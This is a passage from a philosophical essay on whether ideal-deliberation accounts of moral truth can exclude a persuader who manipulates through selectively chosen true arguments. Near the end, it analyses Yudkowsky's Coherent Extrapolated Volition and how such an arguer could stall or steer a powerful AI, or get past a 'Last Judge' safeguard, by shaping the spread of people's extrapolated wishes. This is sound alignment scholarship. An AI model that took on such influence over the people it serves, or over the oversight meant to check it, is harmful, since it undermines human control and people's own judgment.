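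Brandt also recognized that his test might condemn too much. We learn to love our mothers partly by associating them with comfort, so someone who kept reminding herself that her mother and the comfort are different things could conceivably love her mother less. Piper quotes him worrying that a broad version of the test would make "affection for one's mother" irrational, along with a liking for Christmas carols. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repetition would actually weaken it. Piper objects that this makes no difference, because what would actually happen under imagined conditions is still only something we conceive of. That objection seems too quick, since we can conceive of salt not dissolving in water while knowing that it would. The real difficulty is that the result may depend on the number of repetitions, because someone's love for her mother might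 survive a hundred reminders but not ten thousand.

Brandt allows facts to be presented with repetition, vividness and good timing, so an arguer could manipulate people by choosing which facts to repeat, and when. Piper reports that Brandt accepted that people can't hold every feature of their options equally in mind at once. Sennett asks why Brandt allows these techniques but not relaxation, since none of the four seems essential to appreciating a fact. He adds that many of the therapies Brandt drew on combined facts with relaxation or hypnosis, so their success doesn't show that facts alone can change desires. Requiring equal repetition would bring back the problem of counting arguments, since the arguer could split one convenient fact into twenty.

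### Asking Clara first

A theorist could let the rule vary by person, admitting only influences that the person would approve of beforehand. This suits accounts that take their authority from a person's own attitudes. It also deals well with the novel and the machine, since Clara will refuse both if she knows what they would do to her.

She might not refuse if she knew less. Suppose the arguer tells her only that the book contains no errors and that nearly all its readers are glad they read it. Both statements are true, and she may well agree to read it. The arguer can thus get her permission with the same selective emphasis he would have used to change her mind.

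To prevent this, the theorist could require that Clara know the outcome before she decides. But then she can turn down any argument because she dislikes where it leads. Dietrich and List give the example of a racist who gives up his racism after bonding with a new neighbour of a different race. If someone had warned him what the friendship would do, he might have avoided the neighbour. The rule would then exclude the friendship from his ideal deliberation, and if nothing he approved of could change his mind, his racist judgments would be true for him.

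The theorist could ask people to approve general methods, such as reading novels and getting to know their neighbours, without considering the results in each case. The racist might then have to meet his neighbour. But Clara, who thinks novels are a good way to learn about life, would have to read the novel that makes her an egoist.

### Asking her afterwards

If the theorist requires that people approve of the influence afterwards, the racist's friendship passes because he is glad that he changed. A sales pitch that wore Clara down until she agreed fails if she resents it the next day. But the novel's readers and the machine's users are also glad afterwards, so the novel and the machine pass too.

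Approval afterwards is easy to get because the person who gives it already has the values that the process produced. As an egoist, Clara is glad that the novel saved her a tenth of her income, but if she were an altruist, she would be glad that she had left it alone. Suppose an arguer can get her to accept any combination of 50 yes-or-no verdicts. To pass a test of later approval, he only needs her to accept one more, that he persuaded her in the right way, and she will often accept it without any effort from him.

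The rule would exclude some good influences. After watching a film about factory farming, a man might become convinced that eating meat is wrong and wish he had never seen the film, because he misses bacon. The rule would exclude the film even if it showed him only facts.

A stricter version would require that Clara still approve of the method if it had led to a conclusion she now rejects. If she praises the egoist novel but would object to an equally powerful novel that made people generous, she approves only of the result. Some converts would fail this test. But the arguer could also teach her to admire powerful novels whatever they lead readers to believe, as many people who love literature already do, and she would then pass.

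### One small change at a time

The theorist could also have Clara change gradually. She approves one small change and lives with it, and then the slightly different person she has become decides whether to make the next. She never has to judge a version of herself that she can't understand, as she might if she were asked to trust a being with vastly more knowledge. The early steps can be as ordinary as getting a night's sleep or getting out of danger, which nearly everyone would accept help them think better. A rested Clara can probably choose her next step better than a tired one.

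Stepwise approval is a sensible way to make practical decisions. It works best while there are obvious problems to fix, and even then a step can change the relative strength of conflicting desires. A long rest, for example, might strengthen Clara's wish for an easier life relative to her wish to help. As a definition of moral truth, stepwise approval has the same weakness as the dogfighting standard that drifted a little each day, even though Clara approves each step.

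Suppose Clara's moral outlook consists of 50 yes-or-no verdicts, and each step reverses a different one. After each step, she still agrees with her previous self on 49 of the 50, or 98%. But after 25 steps she agrees with her original self on only half, and after 50 on none, although she approved every change. If she would approve any single reversal, an arguer who chose the steps could lead her to any of the 2⁵⁰ possible outlooks (more than a quadrillion) in at most 50 steps.

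He could use this to get her through the novel. If she read one chapter a night, the first might convince her only that she needn't feel guilty about taking a holiday, and she might welcome that. By the time she approved of the last chapter, she would already be almost an egoist. The machine could work the same way, with sessions that grow five minutes longer each day.

Clara wouldn't approve every change, but a verdict she would defend today may seem less worth defending once the arguer has changed the verdicts that support it. Suppose her 50 verdicts form a circle in which each supports its two neighbours. If she gives up a verdict once one of its neighbours has gone, a single concession lets the arguer reverse the other 49 one by one, but if she holds on until both have gone, a single concession gets him no further. Making the steps small therefore doesn't protect her, because her protection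 depends on how her verdicts support each other.

Requiring her verdicts to be consistent after every step would block some of the arguer's paths, because she couldn't reverse a verdict while she still held others that imply it. But the requirement could also trap her, like the simulated deliberator who couldn't change her theory and her commitments at once.

The theorist could ask the original Clara to approve the whole series of steps in advance, but she could then refuse any series whose outcome she disliked, as the racist could refuse the friendship. Or the theorist could forbid any series from changing more than ten of her original verdicts. That would prevent a complete reversal, but it would also stop a woman from a harsh and narrow community who wanted to make an eleventh change after ten she was glad of. And it wouldn't hinder an arguer who works for a yacht dealer, because he needs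 to change only Clara's verdict on giving.

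## Whether evaluative limits on deliberation make the account circular or trivial

A theorist who can't find a neutral rule against manipulation could instead say that ideal deliberators respond only to good reasons. Clara would then be safe from the egoist novel. Suppose it works on her by dwelling on how seldom anyone thanks donors. A lack of thanks isn't a good reason to let a clinic close. The racist could still learn from his new neighbour, because getting to know the man gives him good reasons to change his view.

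This limit sorts the examples the way most people would. But the theorist now has to explain what makes a reason good.

### Good reasons and right verdicts

Suppose a lack of thanks is a bad reason to stop giving, whatever anyone would conclude after deliberating. The arguer can't change that fact, so he can't win by complaining about ingratitude. But the theorist wanted ideal deliberation to explain such facts, and she has now used one to define it. If good reasons already favour giving, they seem to be enough to make it right, and Clara's endorsement shows only that she has noticed them. The theorist has therefore moved from the constitutive reading to the tracking reading.

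She could avoid the circle by taking facts about reasons as given and constructing only moral facts from them. This is coherent but explains less than it seems to. To exclude the arguer, she must take it as a fact that Clara's comfort is a poor reason to abandon the patients, and anyone who doubts that Clara ought to give will doubt that too.

A defender of the account could instead define good reasons as whichever ones lead to the right verdict. Giving is then right if and only if Clara would endorse it when moved by reasons that lead her to the right verdict. That is true, but an altruist and an egoist can both accept it and still disagree about everything else. Mark Johnston and Crispin Wright, who both wrote about concepts that depend on human responses, warned against "whatever it takes" conditions like this one. The same formula fits anything that people can judge correctly. A table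 is square if and only if people would judge it square under whatever conditions it takes to judge shapes correctly, yet nobody thinks their judgments make it square. The formula therefore doesn't support the constitutive claim that giving is right because Clara would endorse it. It also can't exclude the arguer's influence, since we would have to know whether Clara ought to give before we could tell whether his reasons were good.

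A definition can repeat the word it defines and still be informative. "Red things are those that look red to people with normal eyesight in daylight" uses "red" twice, but we can find out whether it is daylight without knowing which things are red. We could also check whether Clara had thought about giving for a month without knowing whether she ought to give, but we would already have to know which reasons are good to check whether she responded only to good ones.

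### Enoch's watch

A theorist can avoid both circularity and triviality by describing the ideal conditions in plain factual terms, such as full information, but she then needs a reason for choosing those conditions. Enoch (2005) argues in *Why idealize?* that a theorist who thinks ideal deliberation constitutes moral truth is unlikely to have one.

He compares idealizing to charging a watch's batteries. Charging them makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with dying batteries would be right whatever it showed, and nobody would have this reason to charge them. A realist can similarly say that information and calm help people discover what is valuable, but a constitutive theorist can't, because she thinks the idealized person's response makes things valuable.

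She might answer that idealizing gives more plausible results than relying on people's actual desires. As Sobel explains, Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but replies that a theory needs more than plausible results, since many different theories could give the same ones.

She might also appeal, as Lewis did, to what people ordinarily do. When they are unsure whether something would be good, they try to imagine it more fully, and they put more trust in the desires they then have. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps without realising it, that there are independent values for imagination to reveal. He imagines atheists who say that an act is religiously required if and only if a prophet in ideal conditions would sense that it was. Religious people may well care whether a prophet meets those conditions, but only because they think such a prophet is better placed to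 find out what God requires, and the atheists who still use this test no longer have that reason for it.

Enoch makes a large exception for theorists who want to revise ordinary thought. A theorist who thinks people wrongly assume that there are independent values may be able to justify keeping parts of the practice on other grounds. Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories as revisions of this kind, so Enoch's challenge threatens fewer of them than it first seems to. But Enoch insists that even a reviser can't say she idealizes in order to track an independent truth.

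### What the arguer distorts

A constitutive theorist therefore can't say that the arguer makes Clara's judgment a worse guide to an independent truth, as a magnet makes a mechanical watch a worse guide to the time. If the theorist calls him a distorting influence, she must explain why the verdict Clara would reach without him is the undistorted one, which the compass reply assumed.

We can protect a procedure to keep it fair, as well as to help it track the truth. A lottery draw makes certain numbers the winning ones, and there is no earlier fact about which numbers ought to win. Players still insist that the balls weigh the same and that no ticket holder touches the machine, because they want the draw to be fair. A constitutive theorist could likewise exclude the arguer because it is unfair for the yacht dealer's employee to settle what Clara owes the patients.

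This is a good reason to exclude him, but it appeals to a value. If fairness matters whatever anyone would endorse, then at least one moral truth doesn't depend on deliberation. If it matters only because Clara cares about it, she can exclude the arguer for as long as she does. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay that doubts whether idealization can supply an authoritative standard of value, comes close to this second position. On the version it favours, people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give the results of various processes. Clara can choose to give the arguer's process no authority, but she would be deciding this rather than discovering what her ideal deliberation contains.

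Fairness also excludes only people who rig the procedure. It does nothing about chance influences, such as the books on the library shelf.

### Seeing an option as it is

Sobel thinks subjectivists have always had a good reason to idealize. Suppose someone wants to find out which flavour of ice cream a woman likes best. The woman might cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that traces of toothpaste don't always spoil the same flavour. The tester doesn't need a prior view about which flavour she should prefer, and could run the test blind. The precautions give the woman an accurate impression of what eating each flavour is like.

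Sobel applies the same idea to desires in general. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. In a sense, she wants a marriage she has falsely imagined, not the one she would get. Idealization corrects her picture of the marriage, so it has an independent truth to track, but that truth is about what the marriage would be like, not about its value. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had already asked for "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual". Sobel adds that theorists could hardly have chosen full information to rig the results, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

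In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch replied to Sobel by repeating that these theorists rarely count all of our actual responses. They privilege some over others, and using accuracy as the basis for this needs as much justification as using anything else. The ice cream taster presumably wants to enjoy her ice cream, so accurate information serves an aim she already has. But a man might prefer a flattering picture of his marriage to a perfect forecast of it. If accurately informed desires have authority over him even though he doesn't care about accuracy, that authority looks rather like an independent norm.

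Sobel's best answer is that anyone who thinks desires matter has to care what those desires are for. That seems right, and it makes requiring accuracy much less arbitrary than, say, asking what people would want when drunk. He is defending an account of what benefits a person, though he thinks the defence also applies to reasons for action.

Sobel's rationale would let a theorist undo some of the changes the arguer causes. If Clara stops giving because she wrongly thinks the clinic has a rich backer, her desire to keep the money rests on a mistake. If she pictures her boat and never the patients, she isn't picturing everything that keeping the money involves. But suppose she pictures all of it accurately and, after the novel, cares less. Her new desire to keep the money and her old desire to give are then both based on an accurate view of the options, and Sobel's rationale gives no basis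 for choosing between them.

A perfect forecast may also be impossible, for reasons like those Rosati gave against full information. Sobel himself argued in 1994 that nobody could accurately sample all their possible first kisses, since someone who has already had several can't experience another as a first.

Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that both critics and defenders have missed that idealization can play very different roles. He thinks subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Idealization can give Clara an accurate picture of her options, or it can work out what she already values by separating her settled concerns from moods, slips and confusions. A theorist who idealizes for this second purpose has a much better reason to exclude the arguer. What Clara values now is a psychological fact that doesn't depend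 on the procedure for finding it out, so Enoch's reason for charging the watch applies. If the arguer changes her values, the procedure becomes worse at revealing what she valued before.

This is the strongest case for excluding him without assuming any moral truth, but it excludes good influences for the same reason. If the racist's friendship gives him a new concern, it too fails to reveal what he already valued. The theorist can admit the friendship's influence only if something in the racist's outlook already counted against his racism. And if Clara's present values don't settle how much she owes the patients, an accurate account of them won't either.

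### A car under orange light

Another reply is that idealizing makes sense even where human responses constitute the facts. Jurjako (2024), in *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, argues for this by comparing reasons with colours. Different mixtures of wavelengths can look exactly alike, and the same mixture can look different to different people. This is part of the evidence that an object is red because it tends to look red to people with normal eyesight in normal conditions. Suppose a woman sees a car under an orange lamp and is inclined to call it blue. She realises that the lamp may mislead her, so she waits to judge until she can see the car in better light. She has good reason to wait even if the car's colour consists in how it looks to people.

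The woman might once have believed that objects had their colours regardless of who looked at them, but giving up that belief wouldn't make her trust daylight any less. Jurjako concludes that Enoch has inferred a claim about the nature of facts from a point about method. A good procedure for judging colours has to track something other than her present impression, but what it tracks can still depend on how people see.

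Jurjako also makes the familiar point that idealizing lets people be wrong about their reasons, like the man in Williams's example who is about to drink petrol, thinking it is gin and tonic. Enoch would say that our practice of correcting such mistakes assumes independent values, but Jurjako cites surveys, like those Hopster discusses, in which ordinary people treat some moral questions as matters of opinion. Sun (2026), in *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, points out that people who say both sides of a dispute could be right may mean only that an act can be right in one situation and wrong in another. If so, the surveys support neither Jurjako nor Enoch.

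The comparison with colour shows that a constitutive theorist can sensibly prefer some conditions to others, but not which ones to prefer. Human eyes work in much the same way, and Jurjako suggests daylight counts as normal because colour vision evolved to help us identify things in it. But he accepts that reasons depend on desires and styles of reasoning, which vary much more than eyes do. One theorist could liken the arguer to the orange lamp, and another to the daylight in which Clara finally saw her life clearly. The need to leave room for error doesn't settle this either. If Clara owed whatever she would conclude after a year with the arguer, she could easily be wrong about it today.

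Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, objects that a moral judgment isn't a response in the way seeing a colour is, because a responsible person judges in light of many moral considerations. That difference helps the arguer, who can change how much weight Clara gives each consideration even though he can't talk anyone into seeing a grey car as red.

We may also lose more by revising our view of reasons than by revising our view of colours. Sun suggests that people have a concept of moral reasons because they want to mark some things as mattering regardless of what anyone cares about. If nothing matters in that way, it isn't obvious why anyone should keep a revised concept. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, replies that whether people would find the revised concept pointless is an empirical question. He expects moral practices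 to survive because they are useful to social creatures.

### Taking the rules of evidence as given

A theorist may do better to borrow norms for belief than to rely on facts about good reasons. She could accept that there are correct ways to form beliefs about ordinary facts, require ideal deliberators to follow them, and construct only moral truth from their deliberation. This isn't circular, since the norms don't refer to right and wrong. The requirement also has a clear rationale, because whether the clinic needs money is independent of what Clara thinks, and careful reasoning makes her more likely to reach the correct answer.

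These norms exclude much more than lies. Suppose Clara knows that either 80% or 20% of the clinic's patients recover, and she thinks the two equally likely. The arguer shows her the genuine records of five patients who didn't recover. If he picked them at random, this result is (0.8 / 0.2)⁵ = 1,024 times as likely if 20% recover as if 80% do, so she should be about 99.9% sure that the rate is 20%. But if he searched hundreds of records for five failures, he would have found them either way, so she should still think the two rates equally likely. If she knows or suspects how he chose the records, she can avoid being misled by the selection without taking any view about ethics.

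Now suppose she learns the true recovery rate, so they no longer disagree about the clinic, and the arguer asks why she should care whether strangers recover. She discounted the records he selected because they misled her about how many patients recover. On a constitutive account, whether she should care is not an independent fact, so his selection of arguments can't mislead her about it in the same way. Norms for belief therefore justify correcting her factual beliefs, including those she formed from a biased selection of truths, but not excluding the arguer.

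Borrowing the rules of evidence is also a problem for anyone who is a constructivist about all reasons. Street thinks that reasons for belief depend on a person's standpoint too, so she can't simply take those rules as given. A constructivist about morality alone can, but she has to explain why she accepts independent norms for belief while rejecting them for action. If she rejects independent moral truths because they would be mysterious, or because evolution gives us no reason to think we could detect them, critics can raise the same doubts about truths concerning what we ought to believe. She could reply that norms for belief are just methods that tend to produce true beliefs, and that whether a method does so is an ordinary fact. But Clara would then have a reason to follow them only if she wanted true beliefs, and the arguer might be able to change what she wants.

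Jurjako relies on a thin idea of rationality, which consists mainly of keeping track of information and avoiding thoughts and actions that defeat one's own concerns. He doesn't try to define it in wholly non-normative terms, and points out that biology and cognitive science use the idea without such a definition. Leaving it partly normative also helps him answer Derek Parfit's objection that claims about reasons become trivial if they only describe a person's psychology. "Clara has a reason to give" would then merely predict what she would do under certain conditions. Jurjako answers that rationality is a standard people can fail to meet, so the claim is more than a prediction. But Sun argues that if rationality is irreducibly normative, it may be open to the same doubts that Jurjako raises about independent reasons.

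A thin standard of rationality also does little to stop the arguer, since the converted Clara pursues her own comfort without defeating any of her concerns. Jurjako allows people to refine the standard through experience and negotiation, but the arguer could take part in the negotiation. Williams, whom Jurjako follows here, wrote that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He didn't find this vagueness embarrassing, and it needn't be if it means only that some people have no definite reason either way. But it is a serious problem for a theorist who needs the boundary to exclude the arguer's conversions.

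## Counting only verdicts that survive every line of argument

If no rule keeps the arguer out of ideal deliberation, a theorist could let him in and stop caring where any single conversation ends. She would consider all the permitted routes together and accept only *robust verdicts*, which do well enough across them. "Well enough" could mean at least four things. A moral claim might be true for a person if and only if, and because, it meets one of these criteria:

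- **Every route:** she would endorse it at the end of every permitted route.
- **Some route:** she would endorse it at the end of at least one.
- **A share of routes:** she would endorse it at the end of some stated share of them, such as two thirds.
- **Never overturned:** she would endorse it at some stage, and no further argument would ever make her give it up.

### Two routes out of six

The woman who gives most weight to the last argument she hears is a convenient test case. If she hears one argument for tithing and two against, she endorses the tithing claim in two of the six possible orders and rejects it in the other four.

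| Criterion | "I ought to give a tenth" | "It's not the case that I ought to" |
|---|---|---|
| Every route | Not true | Not true |
| Some route | True | True |
| At least a third of routes | True | True |
| More than half of routes | Not true | True |

A theorist who requires only a share of the routes has to set that share above a half, or a claim and its denial could both be true. Even that doesn't prevent contradictions among larger groups of claims. The man with the expensive suit has three convictions that can't all be true. Suppose he has six routes and gives up the first conviction on two of them, the second on another two and the third on the last two. He keeps each conviction on four routes out of six. If the required share is two thirds, all three are true for him, although he never holds all three at the end of any route. In general, *n* claims that can't all be true can each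 hold on as many as (*n* − 1)/*n* of the routes, so a required share of 99% still allows a contradiction among a hundred claims. The every-route criterion never allows one if each of his endpoints is consistent.

### Supervaluation

The every-route criterion resembles *supervaluation*, a treatment of vague words. We can acceptably draw the line between bald and not bald in many places. Supervaluation counts "he is bald" as true if it is true wherever we acceptably draw the line, false if it is false wherever we acceptably draw it, and indeterminate otherwise. A moral theorist can replace lines with routes, so that a claim is true if the deliberator would endorse it on every route, false if she would reject it on every route, and indeterminate if her verdict depends on the route.

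More truths survive this test than one might expect. Suppose that, depending on the line of argument, Clara concludes that she owes the clinic 2%, 5%, 10% or 15% of her income. It is indeterminate whether she owes at least 10%, but it is true that she owes at least 2% and false that she owes more than 15%. For the man with the suit, none of the three convictions is true, but it is true that at least one of them is mistaken.

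Counting only verdicts that survive every line of argument also has an odd consequence. On each of Clara's routes she owes some exact percentage, so it is true that she owes an exact percentage. But no one percentage is the verdict on every route, so there is no particular percentage that it is true she owes. Defenders of supervaluation accept the parallel result about baldness, that it is true that some single hair makes the difference, although this is not true of any particular hair. People may find this result harder to accept when it concerns what they owe to the sick.

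In return, the theorist avoids capture. The routes count whether or not anyone takes them, so Clara's duties don't depend on who hired the arguer, provided that her start state stays fixed. The theorist also doesn't need to say what Clara would conclude if left alone.

The drawback is that a single unusual route can keep a moral claim from being true. If one permitted route in a billion ends with Clara admiring torture, then it is indeterminate for her whether torture is wrong. A theorist who can't accept this will want to go back to counting the share of routes that reach a verdict, and require, say, 99.9% of them.

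### Who weighs the routes

Calculating the share of orders that end in endorsement requires weighting the orders, and the six have equal weight only because nobody has suggested another weighting. The woman always sides with the last argument she hears, so with equal weights this share equals the share of arguments in favour. An arguer who splits his one argument for tithing into four raises it from a third (2 orders out of 6) to two thirds (480 out of 720).

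If the theorist weights each route by how likely the woman is to take it, the weights depend on whom the woman is likely to meet, and therefore on how many arguers the charities and yacht dealers can afford. If there are infinitely many routes, even counting them equally has no clear meaning. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if we list them in the usual order, but only a third are if we list two odd numbers, then one even number, and so on. If the theorist stipulates the weights instead, she faces Enoch's question again, since she needs a reason for choosing them other than their tendency to give the right answers.

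### Endorsed and never overturned

The fourth criterion is what Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, calls *superassertibility*. A statement is superassertible if someone could be justified in asserting it in some state of information and would stay justified however much that information grew or improved. The American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce identified truth with what people would be justified in believing at the ideal limit of inquiry, when all the relevant information is in. Wright suspects this limit is a myth. Superassertibility requires no counting, and because it doesn't require deliberation to end, it suits ethics well if the arguments never run out.

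Wright offers this account of truth only for subjects where it makes no sense to suppose that the truth might be something people could never recognise. Comedy is his clearest example, since it is hard to see how a joke could be funny if no human being could, even in principle, find it funny. Many people would say much the same about morality. For them, a moral truth could be any claim we can justify by the standards of moral thinking and still justify however carefully we look into it.

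Wright allows that moral thinking might gradually refine these standards and converge, but also that the standards might belong to one culture or period. He also suggests that people can disagree about mercy killing, sexual morality or the status of animals without either side being ignorant or irrational. For Wright, this counts against realism, because a realist has to explain why one side is failing to see what is there. But it also limits superassertibility, because if neither side is making a mistake that further inquiry would expose, neither side's view may ever become secure.

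Another difficulty arises when a route through deliberation changes the person who takes it. Depending on when Clara reads the egoist novel, she may permanently reject tithing or permanently accept it, so the criterion makes both verdicts true. The theorist can avoid this if any two stages of deliberation can lead to a shared later stage, because a consistent Clara couldn't hold both verdicts there. This usually works for differences in information, which can be pooled, but it is much less clear that a committed egoist and a committed altruist could reach a shared stage.

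An arguer who can still reach Clara at every later stage causes the opposite problem, because no verdict is then secure. The deliberator who averages all the arguments she has heard, starting from 0.5, stands at about 0.67 after 200 arguments for tithing and 100 against. Another 101 arguments against bring her to 200.5/402, just under 0.5, and she changes sides. Each reversal takes a longer run of arguments than the last, but an arguer who never runs out can always bring about another. Neither the tithing claim nor its denial is then superassertible.

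That result threatens the idea that superassertibility is a kind of truth. Wright holds that any notion of truth must obey the rule that "P" is true if and only if P. Suppose that truth is superassertibility and that the arguer can always overturn the tithing claim. Then the claim isn't true, so by the rule it's not the case that she ought to give a tenth. The denial is therefore true and must be superassertible, but it isn't. Deborah Smith (2007) raises a more general doubt. She argues that Wright's attempt to prove that superassertibility obeys such a rule needs an implausible premise and is invalid in intuitionistic logic, a weaker logic that people who accept superassertibility as truth have independent reasons to adopt. Supervaluation has a similar problem, and theorists who identify truth with truth on every route generally have to restrict the rule.

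### What is left under total and partial control

If an arguer has total control at every stage, no moral claim is true on the every-route or never-overturned criterion, not even the claim that torturing people for amusement is wrong. On the some-route criterion, every moral claim is true and so is its denial. Counting the share of routes that reach a verdict could still give answers, but they would depend entirely on how someone had weighted the routes. So none of the four criteria rescues ideal-deliberation accounts from such an arguer.

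An arguer with only partial control leaves in place the verdicts he can't argue her out of. If 50 moral questions interest her and he can control her verdicts on only 30, the every-route criterion can still yield verdicts on the other 20. The criterion can therefore be more or less empty, and how much of morality survives is partly an empirical question. In Freivogel's simulations, almost no start state led to endpoints that disagreed about every sentence, though no arguer was trying to make them disagree. Among real people, condemnation of pushing a man to his death might survive an arguer who could only reorder the cases, but some people gave it up after a page of argument.

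An idea might also survive every route only because it is so contagious that the deliberator will accept it whatever they hear before or after it. It would then count as true under the every-route criterion. A realist could still say that the idea was irresistible and false, but a constitutive theorist who has adopted this criterion has no other standard of truth to judge it by.

### Whether a stable belief can be false

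A debate about self-doubt bears directly on this. Expressivists, the successors of the emotivists, think moral judgments express attitudes resembling desires. Simon Blackburn's *quasi-realism* tries to show that an expressivist can still say everything ordinary people say about moral truth and error, including "I think stealing is wrong, but I might be mistaken". *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* (Bex-Priestley 2018) sets out Blackburn's explanation of this kind of doubt. Blackburn admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. When he worries that one of his moral views is mistaken, he worries that he would give it up if he had more of these.

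Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, argues that this explanation fails for a person's most basic convictions. He calls a belief *stable* if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. Caligula's belief in torture is false, but it might be stable, because he may be perfectly coherent and approve of no change that would shake it. So other people can have stable moral beliefs that are mistaken. But if being mistaken means that some change I regard as an improvement would change my mind, then none of my own stable beliefs can be mistaken. I would be guaranteed against a kind of error that everyone else can make, which looks unbearably smug.

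Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that a person would regard as improvements. Blackburn accepts that a belief is true if no real improvement would undermine it. But he might, like Caligula, be too insensitive to recognise what would improve him, so he has no guarantee that a belief is true just because it would survive every change he could recognise as an improvement.

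Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, thinks this reply is sound but incomplete, because Blackburn doesn't say exactly what someone is thinking when she calls a belief stable but adds that it might be wrong. Philosophers have tried to complete the reply in several ways. Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, proposes that such remarks express moral uncertainty. Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, keeps the link between correctness and stability through improvement, and answers the charge of smugness by treating fundamental disagreements between reasonable outlooks as indeterminate. Bex-Priestley accepts that expressivists can't coherently think themselves fundamentally mistaken, but doesn't think this is a bad result.

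As an expressivist, Blackburn doesn't have to say what makes a moral belief true. A constitutive theorist who uses the never-overturned criterion does, and both sides of his distinction cause her problems. If "improvement" means whatever the deliberator regards as one, an arguer can make a moral belief true for someone by making it stable. He could persuade Clara to become an egoist and then convince her that critics of egoism are never worth hearing. Her egoism would then be stable, and so true for her. If "improvement" means what really is one, the theorist needs a standard that doesn't come from Clara, and the attempts to find one were either circular or produced rules too weak to stop the arguer.

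The point at which Clara has to approve of the changes also matters. Ridge distinguishes three versions of stability, and Clara's original belief that she ought to give shows how much they differ. Suppose the only thing that could make her abandon that belief is the egoist novel, which she reads a chapter a night.

- *From-now stability* considers only changes that she would regard as improvements today. She would refuse the novel today, so her belief is stable.
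- *Endgame stability* considers changes that she would regard as improvements once they were over. She would be glad to have read the novel, so her belief is unstable.
- *Each-stage stability* considers changes that she would regard as improvements as each one happened. She would welcome every chapter when she came to it, so her belief is unstable.

Ridge prefers the each-stage version because a believer cannot rationally abandon a belief that is stable in this sense. This standard is very demanding when someone else can choose the stages.

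### An AI that acts only on agreement

The fullest attempt to put robust verdicts to use is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a plan for a hugely powerful AI whose builders don't trust their own moral views. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act only where those extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky presents this as a starting point, which could replace itself with something else if that is what people would want. The plan doesn't define moral truth, and he denies that the result would have any moral authority.

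Three quantities give the AI reasons to hold back:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wish is. A person might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee.
- *Muddle* is how far her wishes conflict with themselves. She might not want the banana if she got it, and complain if she didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now. She might agree at once, or only after years of education, or find the wish incomprehensible.

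Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier for people's extrapolated wishes to stop something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have, but it doesn't justify filling our lives with it. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI must leave the problem alone rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

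(Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky has second thoughts about some of this. He worries that requiring so much agreement from the start would make it hard to improve the AI's own rules, and suggests that the rules about agreement may belong to the society it creates, not to the initial program.)

He expects people to agree more than they do now, partly because many disputes rest on factual mistakes and partly because goodwill adds up across people, while the wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King, for example, both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests, more modestly, that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips. A commenter in the forum discussion *CEV* objects that agreement becomes harder the further we extrapolate, because people's ideals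 diverge more than their everyday wishes do.

If people don't agree, Yudkowsky forbids the AI to force an answer. Its builders may try a few other reasonable definitions of what humanity wants, such as extrapolating a little further, but they may not search through many until one gives a result. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only allow it or switch the AI off. Different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standards, but he doesn't mind which we get as long as life under it is good.

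### If an arguer could widen the spread

A wide spread in what one person might end up wanting needn't matter much to a plan that covers everyone. Suppose each of 10,000 people has an 80% chance of ending up in favour of some measure. If their outcomes are independent, the proportion in favour will almost certainly be between 78% and 82%. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that the AI might predict what humanity would want more reliably than what any one person would want.

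An arguer removes this protection if he can speak to everyone. He might win over nearly everyone with some lines of argument and almost no one with others, so that there is an 80% chance that almost all 10,000 people are in favour and a 20% chance that almost none are. Adding more people then no longer makes the result more predictable. If he could produce such swings on any question he liked, the AI would have nothing to act on. It would leave those questions open or, if there were enough of them, shut down. Yudkowsky accepts that enough spread would defeat the plan, because there would be no fact about what humanity wanted.

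This is much safer than capture. The yacht dealer couldn't get the AI to work for him just by showing that people's extrapolated wishes could go his way. But he could stop it from working for the clinic, which may be all he wants, because he already has his customers' money. Holding back favours whoever benefits from the status quo. The rule that stopping something takes less agreement than starting it also helps him, since he would need to produce fewer objectors than supporters.

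The AI might try to leave the arguer out. Yudkowsky allows that people, going by their extrapolated wishes, could judge some kinds of social influence not worth extrapolating, such as trashy television. But if the people making that judgment have already heard the arguer, they may well decide that he should stay. Yudkowsky's answer is to start from people as they are now and use their present standards to decide what to include first. That excludes influences people already distrust, but it doesn't exclude a patient speaker who tells the truth.

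An arguer who wanted the AI to act would instead reduce the spread. He would talk to people before the extrapolation began, as an adviser to billions could, until every way of extrapolating their wishes led to his conclusion. The AI would then find little spread, little muddle and a conclusion that people readily accepted once it was explained, so it would have every reason to go ahead. The Last Judge would be a safeguard only if he were one of the few people the arguer hadn't influenced.

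## Setting opposed arguers against each other

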